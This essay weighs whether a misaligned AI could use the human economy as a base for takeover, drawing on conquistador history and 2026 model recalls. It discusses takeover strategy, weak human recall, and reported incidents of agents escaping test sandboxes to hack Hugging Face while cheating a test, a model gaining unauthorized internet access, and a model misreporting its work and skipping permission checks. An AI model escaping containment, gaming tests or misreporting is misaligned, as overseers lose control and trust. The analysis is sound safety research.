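# Whether an economy that is also the intended victim can serve as a base for AI takeover

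## The conquest analogy and the question of a home base

The conquest analogy is an argument that AI systems could take control of the world from a weak starting position, because small groups of people have done something similar. Its usual examples are the Spanish and Portuguese expeditions of the early sixteenth century, in which a few hundred or a few thousand Europeans overthrew or subdued much larger states. But those conquerors had a home country behind them, while an AI system gets its chips, its electricity, the money for both and its permission to operate from the society it would have to overpower. So the analogy holds only if a society can serve as the base for its own conquest, or if a conqueror can do without a base.

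### Misaligned AI and takeover

A misaligned AI system is one that reliably pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. An isolated mistake, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong, does not count. Developers train a modern system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its goals in directly. A system can score well for reasons that lead it to do things the developers did not want in situations the training did not cover. The worrying case is a system with long-term goals, because almost any such goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve after a shutdown. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. The research group AI Impacts points out that it is not obvious that advanced systems will have long-term goals. Without them, they would have less reason to gather resources.

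Takeover means that AI systems gain control over the human future against human wishes, whether or not people survive. The term covers both a violent uprising and a world in which people live comfortably but no longer decide anything important. Writers on the subject often set motives aside and ask only about means. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, for instance, assumes that people keep building systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks how the fight would go. But according to *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, a system that chooses rationally will try for takeover only if it sees a realistic chance of success. A base therefore affects motive as well as means, because a system that expects its power supply to fail the week after an uprising has little reason to start one.

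### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) works out the analogy in detail. Kokotajlo thinks these three men show that a simple picture of conquest is wrong. In that picture, which he spelled out in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, an AI system starts in a laboratory with almost no resources, so it would need god-like intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

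Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He faced an Aztec empire of several million people, whose island capital, Tenochtitlan, held more than 200,000. He took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage and ruled through him for several months, until the city revolted in the summer of 1520 and the Spaniards fled by night with heavy losses. Cortés came back the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and a far larger army of native allies, and the city fell in August 1521.

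Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he entered Inca territory in 1532. *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes*, a review of the role of microbes in history, puts the empire's population at about 10 million. The empire was in the middle of an epidemic and a civil war. Pizarro seized the emperor at a meeting held under a promise of peace and gave orders through him for months. He then killed him and took the capital with the help of Inca generals. The decisive ambush came at the first meeting, but rebellions and fighting among the Spaniards went on for decades, and Kokotajlo dates complete Spanish dominance to 1572.

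Afonso de Albuquerque, the least familiar of the three, planned with the Portuguese king in 1506 to seize the strategic harbours of the Indian Ocean and shut everyone else out of its trade. He usually had around a thousand European soldiers, and his enemies also had gunpowder and sometimes more cannons than he did. In 1511 he used some 1,500 Portuguese and 800 auxiliaries to take Malacca from about 20,000 defenders. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque completed the plan by 1513, which is a little early, since the Portuguese failed to hold Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1507 and secured it only in 1515.

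Kokotajlo concludes from these cases that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about its target and quarrels internally. It needs an advantage in technology and cunning, but a moderate one can be enough. He argues that equipment alone does not explain the conquest of Mexico, because he doubts that 500 local warriors could have done the same if Cortés had given them all his gear, trained them and gone home. He attributes the difference to strategic and diplomatic skill that came from experience, since the Spaniards had done this sort of thing before and their victims had never seen it. On this view, an AI system would not need miraculous weapons. Better software for drones, cyberattacks and persuasion might be enough, and the fight might be between people with AI advisers and people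 without them, with the advisers ending up as the real rulers.

Kokotajlo's three successes are a small sample, and he chose them because they were successes. He replies that he predicted from the first two cases that a third would exist, then went looking and found Afonso. But when a listener at his talk asked about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died "of starvation or something", and he added that Cortés and Pizarro nearly ended the same way. An expedition starves when it outruns its supplies, so the failures are at least as relevant to the question of a base as the famous victories.

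### The dispute over disease

Many readers objected that the American conquests succeeded because of disease. Matthew Barnett, one of the critics whom Kokotajlo credits, argued that smallpox and other Old World infections had wrecked the Aztec and Inca states and that technology and strategy mattered much less. Medical literature tends to support this view. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that the smallpox epidemic of 1519–1520 killed 5 to 8 million people, and *Emergence of epidemic diseases* calls the outbreak at Tenochtitlan the pivotal factor in Cortés's victory.

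Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories. He replied to Barnett that Afonso won without any epidemic, and that even if disease cut the strength of the American empires by 90 percent, the Spaniards still beat opponents perhaps a thousand times their size. Barnett rejected the arithmetic, arguing that a state that loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its chain of command and may hardly be a state any more.

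Kokotajlo wrote down his expectations in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* before he finished his reading. Afterward he thought that Cortés would have had better than a 10 percent chance without smallpox, and possibly better than 50, partly because Cortés had ruled through Moctezuma for months before the disease arrived. One reader complained that the book Kokotajlo relied on dated from the 1830s, before much of the documentary evidence was available. But the timing also counts against his estimate, because the Aztecs had already driven Cortés out of Tenochtitlan when smallpox reached the city in the autumn of 1520.

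None of this settles whether a conqueror needs a base, because an epidemic does not supply him with gunpowder. Afonso's case is relevant to that question, and it is awkward for the analogy. He is the best answer to the objection about disease, but by Kokotajlo's own account he also had the most reinforcements and support from home.

### What a base supplies

Historians call the home country of a colonial empire the metropole. It supplies, authorizes and reinforces the empire's colonizers. A would-be conqueror's base includes whatever gives it resources, replacements, refuge and authority. The metropole usually provides a large part of this, but allies and existing colonies can provide some too.

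Kokotajlo writes that the three conquests were "more or less completed without support from home", and that Cortés in particular was cut off from resupply. This seems too strong. Cortés landed with about 500 soldiers, yet between 2,500 and 3,000 Spanish infantry served in the war before it ended. Ships kept arriving at Veracruz, the port he had founded, with men, horses and gunpowder, some of them during the final siege. Many of the newcomers had set out for other reasons, including a force that the governor of Cuba sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo is right that Spain as a nation did not fight the war, but a conqueror can draw on a home society that never decided to back him.

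**Resources.** The conquistadors' steel, horses, guns and ships came from Europe and its Caribbean colonies. They bought much of this on credit, and Cortés staked everything he had or could borrow. An AI system runs on specialised chips in data centres. Manufacturers make the chips, utilities deliver the power, and the developer pays for both with money from customers and investors. People also install and repair the equipment, and robots can't yet replace them. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, one speaker notes that it is still hard for a machine to pick up an object without crushing it.

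Cortés had to replace dead soldiers with men who came by ship. An AI system is better off, because copying software is quick and a copy doesn't have to be raised. But every copy still needs a chip, and chips wear out. The system's successors are a bigger problem, because developers train the next model and try to choose its goals.

Cortés and Afonso had refuges outside their targets' control. After fleeing Tenochtitlan, Cortés recovered in Tlaxcala, an independent state hostile to the Aztecs. Afonso had his ships and, later, fortified harbours. AI systems, however, run in buildings that companies own and governments can enter. A copy that escaped from its developer would still run on someone else's machine, which gets its power and spare parts from the economy the AI is trying to take over.

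**Authority.** Before Cortés sailed, the governor of Cuba had revoked his commission. Cortés got around this by founding a town and having its council elect him magistrate, which let him claim to answer only to the king. He then made promises to his allies in the king's name. Kokotajlo allows that claiming to speak for a great state may have been crucial to Cortés getting an audience at all. An AI system similarly gets its authority from others. Its developer signs the contracts, its users give it passwords and permission to send messages or spend money, and employees follow its suggestions because their employer put it there.

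### The argument from the missing base

On the AI side, all four lead back to the host economy, meaning the developers, customers, suppliers and states whose activity keeps AI systems running. Cortés was in a similar position for about seven months, while the people of Tenochtitlan housed and fed his men. Then his lieutenant massacred Aztec nobles at a festival. This was the break, the point at which a guest or a system stops serving its host and acts openly against it. The Aztecs stopped the food, closed the roads and raised the bridges. Estimates of the Spanish dead in the escape range from about 400 to more than 1,000. The survivors were able to retreat to Tlaxcala.

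The disanalogy can be stated as an argument, in which "recall" means withdrawing support from an AI system by retraining it, restricting it, taking it off the market or shutting it down.

1. A conqueror needs a base.
2. A base supports only those whose aims it shares or whom it cannot recall.
3. The human economy neither shares a misaligned system's aims nor lacks the power of recall.
4. So the human economy cannot serve as a misaligned system's base.

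The conclusion follows from the second and third steps alone. The first step makes the conclusion important, because a system that needs a base and has no other cannot conquer anything.

I think most people would grant that the argument is valid only if "supports" covers the whole period that matters, but the premises are also open to doubt. Kokotajlo's talk describes conquerors as starting small and winning allies with each victory. If that is right, a conqueror needs its original base only until it has captured a better one. The second premise doesn't allow for error. The governor of Cuba chose Cortés to lead the expedition and only later changed his mind, and a developer could likewise fund a system for years because it wrongly believes the system shares its aims. In the third premise, "the human economy" means many people and firms with competing interests, and the power of recall is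 of little use if those who hold it don't notice the problem or can't agree to act.

People who agree that AI systems depend on the host economy draw opposite conclusions from this. One is that an AI system has to keep the peace, because it would soon stop running if it crippled the people who run its power stations and chip factories. AI Impacts argues that a system would risk its own survival by killing everyone before it could do every job in its own supply chain.

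The other conclusion is that an AI system integrated into the economy does not need to break from it, because people already rely on the system, and it can gain control through the work they hand over while they keep paying for its electricity. The danger is then gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden seizure of power.

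## Whether colonial home countries shared their colonizers' aims

The claim that the conquistadors had a home country behind them may mean that Spain shared their aims, that Spain did not itself suffer the conquest, or that Spain could not easily recall them. The contrast with AI relies on all three, because the human economy supposedly rejects a misaligned system's aims, would lose if it succeeded and can shut it down. But one of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a king might dislike what a conquistador is doing and fail to stop him, but still accept a fifth of the gold.

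Two quarrels among Spaniards make a good test, because both sides kept writing to the king and many of the letters survive.

### Cortés and the governor of Cuba

Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, sent Cortés to Mexico and spent the rest of his life trying to get rid of him. The historian J. H. Elliott argues in *Cortés, Velázquez and Charles V* (1986) that Moctezuma was in some respects the least dangerous of Cortés's enemies, and that Cortés had more to fear from his own countrymen.

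Velázquez's instructions, dated 23 October 1518, allowed Cortés to explore and trade but not to settle. Velázquez could not authorize more because he was still waiting for the king to grant him the right to conquer the mainland, and he sent the expedition mainly to protect his claim. Cortés wanted the conquest for himself. He persuaded Velázquez to add a clause that let him take whatever measures an emergency required, then hurried out of Santiago before the royal licence could arrive. He had left Cuba by February 1519. The king had issued the licence in November 1518, but the news reached Cortés only on 1 July, when he was already on the Mexican coast.

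The two men disagreed about who would own Mexico, but both wanted it for Spain and the Church, and neither was trying to protect the Aztecs. A misaligned AI system's aims might differ from people's aims much more than the two men's aims differed from each other, so their quarrel is better evidence about recall than about conflicting aims.

Velázquez found out what Cortés was doing in late August 1519, when the envoys Cortés had sent to Spain stopped in Cuba. Velázquez's ships failed to catch them, so he raised an army under Pánfilo de Narváez, twice the size of Cortés's. The royal court at Santo Domingo, the highest in the Indies, sent a judge to stop the fleet because it did not want Spaniards killing each other. Velázquez ignored the judge, and Narváez arrested the judge when the fleet landed in April 1520. On 27 May Cortés attacked with fewer than 300 Spaniards, captured Narváez and persuaded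 most of Narváez's roughly 900 men to change sides.

The attempt to recall Cortés thus gave him more Spanish soldiers than he had brought to Mexico. It probably also brought smallpox, which was raging in Cuba when the fleet sailed and which historians generally think Narváez's men carried to Mexico. But the attempt also hurt Cortés badly. In Elliott's view, the march to the coast fatally weakened the Spanish position in Tenochtitlan, where the uprising began while Cortés was away.

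Velázquez also had friends inside Cortés's army. Cortés executed two of them in 1519 for plotting to warn Cuba about the envoys, and then destroyed his own ships, probably to cut the link with Velázquez. Fundación Yuste (2022) repeats a story that Velázquez sponsored an attempt to murder Cortés just before the final assault. The story comes from Bernal Díaz, a soldier who wrote a history of the war.

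Only the king could settle the matter. Cortés's envoys reached Seville in November 1519, but Charles V was about to leave for Germany, where he had just won the imperial election, and the cities of Castile were close to revolt. The envoys caught up with him in March. Juan Rodríguez de Fonseca, the bishop in charge of American affairs, was an ally of Velázquez and wanted Charles to declare Cortés a rebel. By then Charles had seen the Mexican gold, and he put off the decision.

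While Charles was abroad, Fonseca got the regent to send a royal inspector, Cristóbal de Tapia, to take over the government of Mexico and arrest Cortés if he could. Tapia received his commission in April 1521 and landed in December, four months after Tenochtitlan fell. Cortés avoided him. On Christmas Eve, Tapia met representatives of the new Spanish towns, one of which Cortés had founded for the occasion. They used an accepted formula in Castilian law, telling him that they obeyed the king's order but would not comply with it. Tapia took the next ship back, probably after accepting a bribe. Charles named Cortés governor in October 1522, and the news reached Mexico the following September.

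Most of the delay came from divided authority rather than distance. The governor, the judges, the bishop, the regent and the king could not agree on who was disobeying whom. Velázquez needed six months to get Narváez to sea, while the crossing took about six weeks. The envoys reached Seville in a little over three months, but the court then took almost three years to decide. The gold also gave Charles a reason to wait and see.

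Charles eventually removed Cortés from power without a battle. When he made Cortés governor, he also appointed four officials to assist him, and they arrived in 1524. That same year one of Cortés's captains, Cristóbal de Olid, met Velázquez in Cuba, sailed on to Honduras and renounced Cortés's authority. Cortés marched off to punish him, and Mexico City fell into something close to civil war. A royal judge suspended Cortés from office in 1526. Charles later made him a marquis but never gave him back the governorship. None of this helped the Aztecs, because Charles kept the territory Cortés had conquered.

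### Gonzalo Pizarro and the New Laws

In Peru the king and the colonists disagreed about the treatment of native people as well as ownership. The conquerors lived off encomiendas, royal grants that gave a Spaniard the tribute of a native community in return for defending it and teaching it Christianity. Many holders treated these communities brutally. On 20 November 1542, after hearing from lawyers and theologians, King Charles issued the New Laws, which abolished forced personal service and stopped families from passing encomiendas on indefinitely. He sent a viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, and four judges to enforce them.

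*Palabras que no fueron olvidadas* (Angeli, 2012), a study of the legal arguments in the revolt that followed, describes how this mission failed. The judges wanted to study conditions in Peru before they applied the laws. The viceroy, an old and inflexible man, wanted to apply them at once and went ahead to Lima without his colleagues. When the judges arrived, they broke regulations by moving into the houses of rich settlers. One of them, Diego Vázquez de Cepeda, lodged with a widow in whose house the opposition met. Gonzalo Pizarro, Francisco's younger brother and a powerful encomienda holder himself, led the opposition.

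Gonzalo relied on the formula that the towns of Mexico had used against Tapia. It allowed a subject who thought a royal order unjust to acknowledge it, delay carrying it out and petition the king to reconsider. The historian Guillermo Lohmann Villena regarded this as a shameless revival of dead medieval doctrine. Angeli disagrees, and the evidence seems to favour him. A royal order of 1508 had told the governor of the Indies to do this when the king had acted on bad information, and Charles's own envoy later accepted that the rebels had been within their rights. The Spanish crown made laws for places that few people at court had seen, so it had good reason to let its officials send an order back. But the formula also gave anyone who wanted to resist recall a lawful way to begin.

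Núñez Vela refused to hear the petitions. All but one of the judges turned against him, and his opponents arrested him and shipped him out of Lima. He got free, raised an army and died on 18 January 1546 in the battle of Añaquito, near Quito. Charles had already repealed the ban on inheriting encomiendas, which the viceroy was fighting to enforce, in 1545. Four weeks after the battle Charles, who can't yet have known that the viceroy was dead, wrote Gonzalo a friendly letter that blamed the trouble on the viceroy's harshness.

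Pedro de la Gasca, a priest and lawyer, carried this letter. According to the encyclopedia entry *Pedro de la Gasca*, he left Spain in 1546 with a secretary and a servant. He also had the repeal, the power to pardon or execute anyone, unlimited credit on the royal treasury and a supply of blank sheets signed by Charles. The blank sheets let him avoid the delay by writing royal orders on the spot. Because he held all the king's powers himself, he could not fall out with his own judges as the viceroy had.

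He tried to win over Gonzalo's followers. In September 1546 he wrote to Gonzalo that the colonists had joined him to protect their own property, not his. The pardon now protected their lives and the repeal protected their estates, so they had no more reason to follow him. Gonzalo's commanders in Panama came to the same conclusion and handed over the isthmus and the fleet.

Gonzalo told a royal messenger early in 1547 that he trusted neither the king nor La Gasca. His lieutenant, Francisco de Carvajal, wanted to make Gonzalo king of Peru, marry him to an Inca princess and grant encomiendas in perpetuity. This would have given the colonists a source of authority and reward that did not depend on Spain. Gonzalo liked the idea but hesitated.

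In October 1547 fewer than 500 of Gonzalo's men still beat about 1,000 royalists at Huarina. But when the two sides met again near Cuzco on 9 April 1548, nearly all of his army of about 900 surrendered or changed sides with almost no fighting. The royalists lost one man and the rebels about 15. La Gasca had Gonzalo executed. By Angeli's count, the revolt had separated Peru from Spain for four years.

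Kokotajlo describes takeover as a diplomatic process in which the winner offers a better Schelling point than his rivals. A Schelling point is an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Kokotajlo's description fits La Gasca better than it fits most conquerors. Once Gonzalo's men expected each other to accept the pardon, nobody wanted to be the last one fighting for him.

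La Gasca's success is encouraging for anyone who hopes to recall an AI system, but there are two catches. First, his offer worked because Gonzalo's followers had interests separate from Gonzalo's. People who help an AI system would also have separate interests, but copies of the system might not. Second, Charles won back the colonists' loyalty by giving up part of a law meant to protect the native population. Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *Gasca, Pedro de la* (2024) calls La Gasca's methods "strictly expedient". Charles really had disagreed with the colonists about how to treat the people they had conquered, but he let them keep their encomiendas in order to keep Peru.

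### Tlaxcala and the other native allies

Spain was not the victim in either quarrel. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the Spanish government spent very little on America and received a great deal, although the inflow of money pushed up prices at home. So that part of the contrast holds for Spain. But Spain was only one part of Cortés's base, and most of his soldiers came from Mexico.

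Kokotajlo puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98 percent. Fundación Yuste's figures for the siege of Tenochtitlan, some 1,000 Spanish infantry and 100 horsemen alongside around 100,000 native allies, imply about 99 percent. Nobody counted the allies carefully, but every serious estimate makes the Spaniards a small minority. Tlaxcala, the most important of these allies, provided both troops and the refuge where Cortés recovered in 1520, which are two of the main things a base supplies.

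Aztec territory surrounded Tlaxcala. Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala* describes two centuries overshadowed by the Aztecs, with almost continuous warfare for many decades. The Tlaxcalans first fought the Spaniards. When they made peace, they explained that they had taken the Spaniards for friends of Moctezuma because so many of his subjects were travelling with them. After that, Tlaxcala's rulers saw Cortés as a way to defeat the Aztecs, which they had not been able to do alone.

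Mexico News Daily describes a treaty that let Tlaxcala keep a separate identity under Spanish rule, with privileges that other native peoples would not have. In return, the Tlaxcalans had to accept the Spanish king and the Catholic faith. They later said Cortés had also promised them several towns and freedom from tribute. Not all their leaders liked the alliance, and when the weakened Spaniards retreated from Tenochtitlan in the summer of 1520, Cortés did not know how Tlaxcala would receive him. The Tlaxcalans could probably have defeated him, but they took him in and a year later helped him destroy the Aztec capital.

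After the conquest, the Tlaxcalans did better than most Indigenous peoples. They had a favoured status under Spanish rule, and in 1535 Charles V granted Tlaxcala the title of city. *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule* argues that the Tlaxcalans used their pact with Cortés to adapt to the new order and keep their language and traditions long afterwards. In 1591, Tlaxcalan families founded six colonies on the northern frontier at the viceroy's request, so the alliance still had some use for both sides seventy years after the conquest.

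But the Tlaxcalans had lost their independence and now had to ask for what they thought Cortés owed them. In the middle of the sixteenth century the city council commissioned the Lienzo de Tlaxcala, a painted cloth almost five metres high that shows the conquest in 87 scenes and gives the Tlaxcalans a large part in it. One copy went to the king. The council wanted more rights, and above all to keep its people out of the encomienda system. It also sent letters, petitions and sworn accounts of its services in a campaign for freedom from tribute that lasted almost two centuries, which suggests that its exemption was not secure.

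The change came because the Tlaxcalans lost leverage, meaning what they could withhold from the Spaniards. In 1520 Cortés needed Tlaxcala's help to survive. After 1521 the Spaniards had no Aztec army to fear, more of them kept arriving, and the Tlaxcalans had no rival power to turn to. In Briefly's interview *Andrea Martinez Baracs, historian*, the interviewer asked whether this was a real alliance or immediate subordination, and Martínez Baracs answered, "We can say both."

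Other allies fared worse. In Guatemala in the 1520s, the Spaniards arrived with thousands of Mexican allies and set two Maya peoples, the Quiché and the Cakchiquel, against each other. The Spaniards also sometimes attacked the groups that were helping them.

### Rivals or a single victim

One objection is that the Tlaxcalans were enemies of the Aztecs, and "natives" was a category that made sense mainly to the Spaniards. On this view, one people helped a foreigner conquer another, and no victim served as the base for its own conquest. Briefly likewise calls it simplistic to portray the Tlaxcalans as traitors, as Mexican historians have done.

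The objection is right about Tlaxcala, but not about all the allies. Texcoco, where Cortés prepared the siege, was one of the three cities that had ruled the Aztec empire together. In Peru, the Inca ruler Manco besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco in 1536, and they probably survived only because of their Andean allies. Their number grew from fewer than 1,000 to more than 4,000 after two of Manco's brothers and other Inca nobles joined them. These allies clearly belonged to the conquered states, and they joined the conquerors because of quarrels inside those states.

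The objection is also weaker than it seems, because if the Tlaxcalans don't count as victims on the grounds that they were a separate people with their own enemies, then the human economy isn't a single victim either. It consists of firms that compete for customers and states that prepare for war with one another. A company that distrusts its own AI system may keep running it because a competitor won't stop running theirs, and a government may do the same if it fears a rival state more than the AI. The Tlaxcalans made a similar judgement when they allied with Cortés, since the Aztecs had been fighting them for generations and he had only a few hundred men.

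The comparison is loose, though. Some differences make a united response more likely today. Rival firms usually share courts and regulators, and even hostile states can sign agreements, whereas Tlaxcala and the Aztecs had no higher authority over them. Firms and states can also read about Tlaxcala, while the Tlaxcalans had little warning of what the Spaniards had done in the Caribbean. Other differences are less encouraging. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés before they joined him and knew he was an armed foreigner with his own plans, whereas a company that runs a misaligned system may think it is using a product. The Tlaxcalans also gained lasting benefits from their bargain, partly because the Spanish kings kept needing loyal subjects and frontier settlers. An AI system that no longer needed people would have less reason to keep its promises.

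### Shared gain and weak recall

The argument from the missing base depends on the assumption that a base supports only those whose aims it shares or whom it cannot recall. That assumption is too strict for the conquistadors, whose backers supported them for a time without fully sharing their aims. Velázquez paid for an expedition whose leader meant to cheat him. Charles kept ruling through colonists whose treatment of the native population he had tried to restrain. The Tlaxcalans wanted to defeat the Aztecs but did not want a Spanish Mexico.

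The people colonizers relied on did expect to gain something, and this mattered. Gonzalo Pizarro's men left him as soon as the king offered them more than he could. The crown's limited ability to recall colonizers also mattered, though it could remove a man across an ocean once it had decided to. A royal official sent Columbus home in chains in 1500, when he was governing a small and disappointing colony. With Cortés, the crown did not decide until the conquest was over. The Tlaxcalans could have stopped him in 1520 but did not want to, and by the time they had reason to regret the bargain, they no longer could.

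These few cases come from one empire, and most are successes, but they still weaken the historical half of the contrast with AI. A conqueror needed supporters who expected a share of the gains and who could not, or would not, stop him in time, but neither his home country nor his allies had to agree with him fully.

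## Whether developers and customers can withdraw support from an AI system

Velázquez knew what Cortés was doing and wanted to stop him, but the army he sent changed sides. Charles V had the power to remove Cortés but didn't use it until well after Tenochtitlan had fallen. Attempts to recall an AI system can fail in the same ways. Someone has to notice a problem, want to act, have the power to act, and do so while the system still depends on human support. The argument from the missing base depends on the assumption that people in the human economy can meet all four conditions.

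Companies have always retired old models, but until 2026 they rarely stopped a new one because they thought it unsafe. Between June and November of that year, the US government and two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, suspended, delayed or abandoned advanced systems several times. These episodes are the best evidence so far on whether recalling an AI system works.

### Who can recall a system

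The developer can use every form of recall, and it is usually the only party that can use any of them before release.

Cloud providers rent out the computers that models run on, and many also sell access to the models. Anthropic, for example, sells its Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. If one of these providers dropped a model, customers could still get it from the others. To stop the model altogether, a provider would have to stop renting computers to the developer, and so lose a very large customer.

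A customer can cancel a subscription or revoke the passwords and permissions it gave the system. That ends the system's access to one household or firm, but it has little effect on the developer unless many customers leave together. A government can give orders to developers, cloud providers and customers, but only where its laws apply.

While a model is used only inside the company that developed it, recall depends almost entirely on the developer, because customers can't withdraw support from a model they have never bought. The most capable models spend months at this stage. Most of OpenAI's trouble in the summer of 2026 came from a research model that it never meant to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, which relays an Axios investigation, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

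### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A US government order led to the fastest of the 2026 recalls. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that it offered to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that day.

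The government issued its directive after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic complied but objected, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the flaw was minor and did not justify recalling a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

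Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the dispute ended. The company trained an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day, after 19 days off sale.

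In *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. 9to5Mac, citing Axios, reports that the administration had already tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing the model. DW reports that OpenAI was also under pressure to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

The US government took Fable 5 away from its users within hours, which shows that it can force a recall, at least from a company that obeys the law. But this was an easy case, because the model had been on sale for only three days, hardly anyone depended on it, and Anthropic's older models kept running. The government was worried about what people might do with the model and had no complaint about the model's own aims. It also used a law meant to keep technology from foreigners, so a developer that could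 verify nationality might have kept serving Americans throughout. A misaligned system could be dangerous even if all its customers were American.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's recalls are more relevant because they followed misbehaviour by the AI systems themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test.

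A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and the company began stopping the tests the same day. It then locked away the weights of the model that had done most of the damage. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can run the model without them. OpenAI also stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then let this work resume in stages.

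OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a broader slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It said it did so because of the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability the company classes as critical. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

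The next pause came about three weeks later, in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun around 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in several ways, and the company fixed the flaws before it restarted training.

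Also in September, OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

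This is the most encouraging of OpenAI's decisions, because the company found the fault in its own tests and withdrew a finished model that was better than its other models at long tasks. But it kept the programme that produced the model. OpenAI said it would now concentrate on making later models safe, and it expected those to be even more capable.

### Anthropic's pauses and the cost of stopping

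After OpenAI disclosed similar problems, Anthropic went back through 141,000 of its own test runs, and on 30 July it announced that Claude models had broken into three organisations. On 31 August it said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside testers and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Anthropic went further on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for the company's next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted time to protect its weights from theft and to work on alignment. He was prepared to extend the delay in January if the work was not far enough along. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced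 AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Stopping costs developers money. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", and OpenAI said that its new security rules had delayed its research at great cost. OpenAI also estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it watches. But neither company seems to have suffered badly. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, links the rise to the news. One day's trading in a newly listed and volatile share is weak evidence against the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down.

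Developers can afford to stop an AI system once its faults are known. They did so repeatedly in 2026, sometimes on their own initiative. But all these pauses were short, and the companies kept selling their other models. A recall would be much harder if it left hospitals and banks without a service they relied on, and reliance on AI is growing.

### Reasons not to act

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were used to, with GPT-5. Many users had grown fond of GPT-4o's manner and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when few people still used it, so the protest only delayed the withdrawal by about six months.

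The GPT-4o case shows that customers, who can supposedly help withdraw a system by ceasing to use it, can also press its developer to keep it. Nobody had accused GPT-4o of plotting anything, and OpenAI would presumably have held firm if it had thought the model dangerous. But GPT-4o won customers over without a strategy, and a system with long-term goals could get the same protection by being pleasant to deal with.

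Competition is a stronger reason not to act. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. When it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped that pledge and no longer committed to pausing when it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The delay it announced in November was therefore voluntary, which speaks well of its intentions, but the company could reverse it if circumstances changed.

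Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he put their lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most. On those numbers, a company can stop for weeks and remain competitive, but a year's pause would leave it behind all its rivals unless they stopped too. But he describes a general halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

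Governments are under similar pressure. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a country that refuses to automate its factories will lose the industry to countries that allow it, and that some country always will. He is writing about robots, but a government considering recalling its best AI systems has the same worry.

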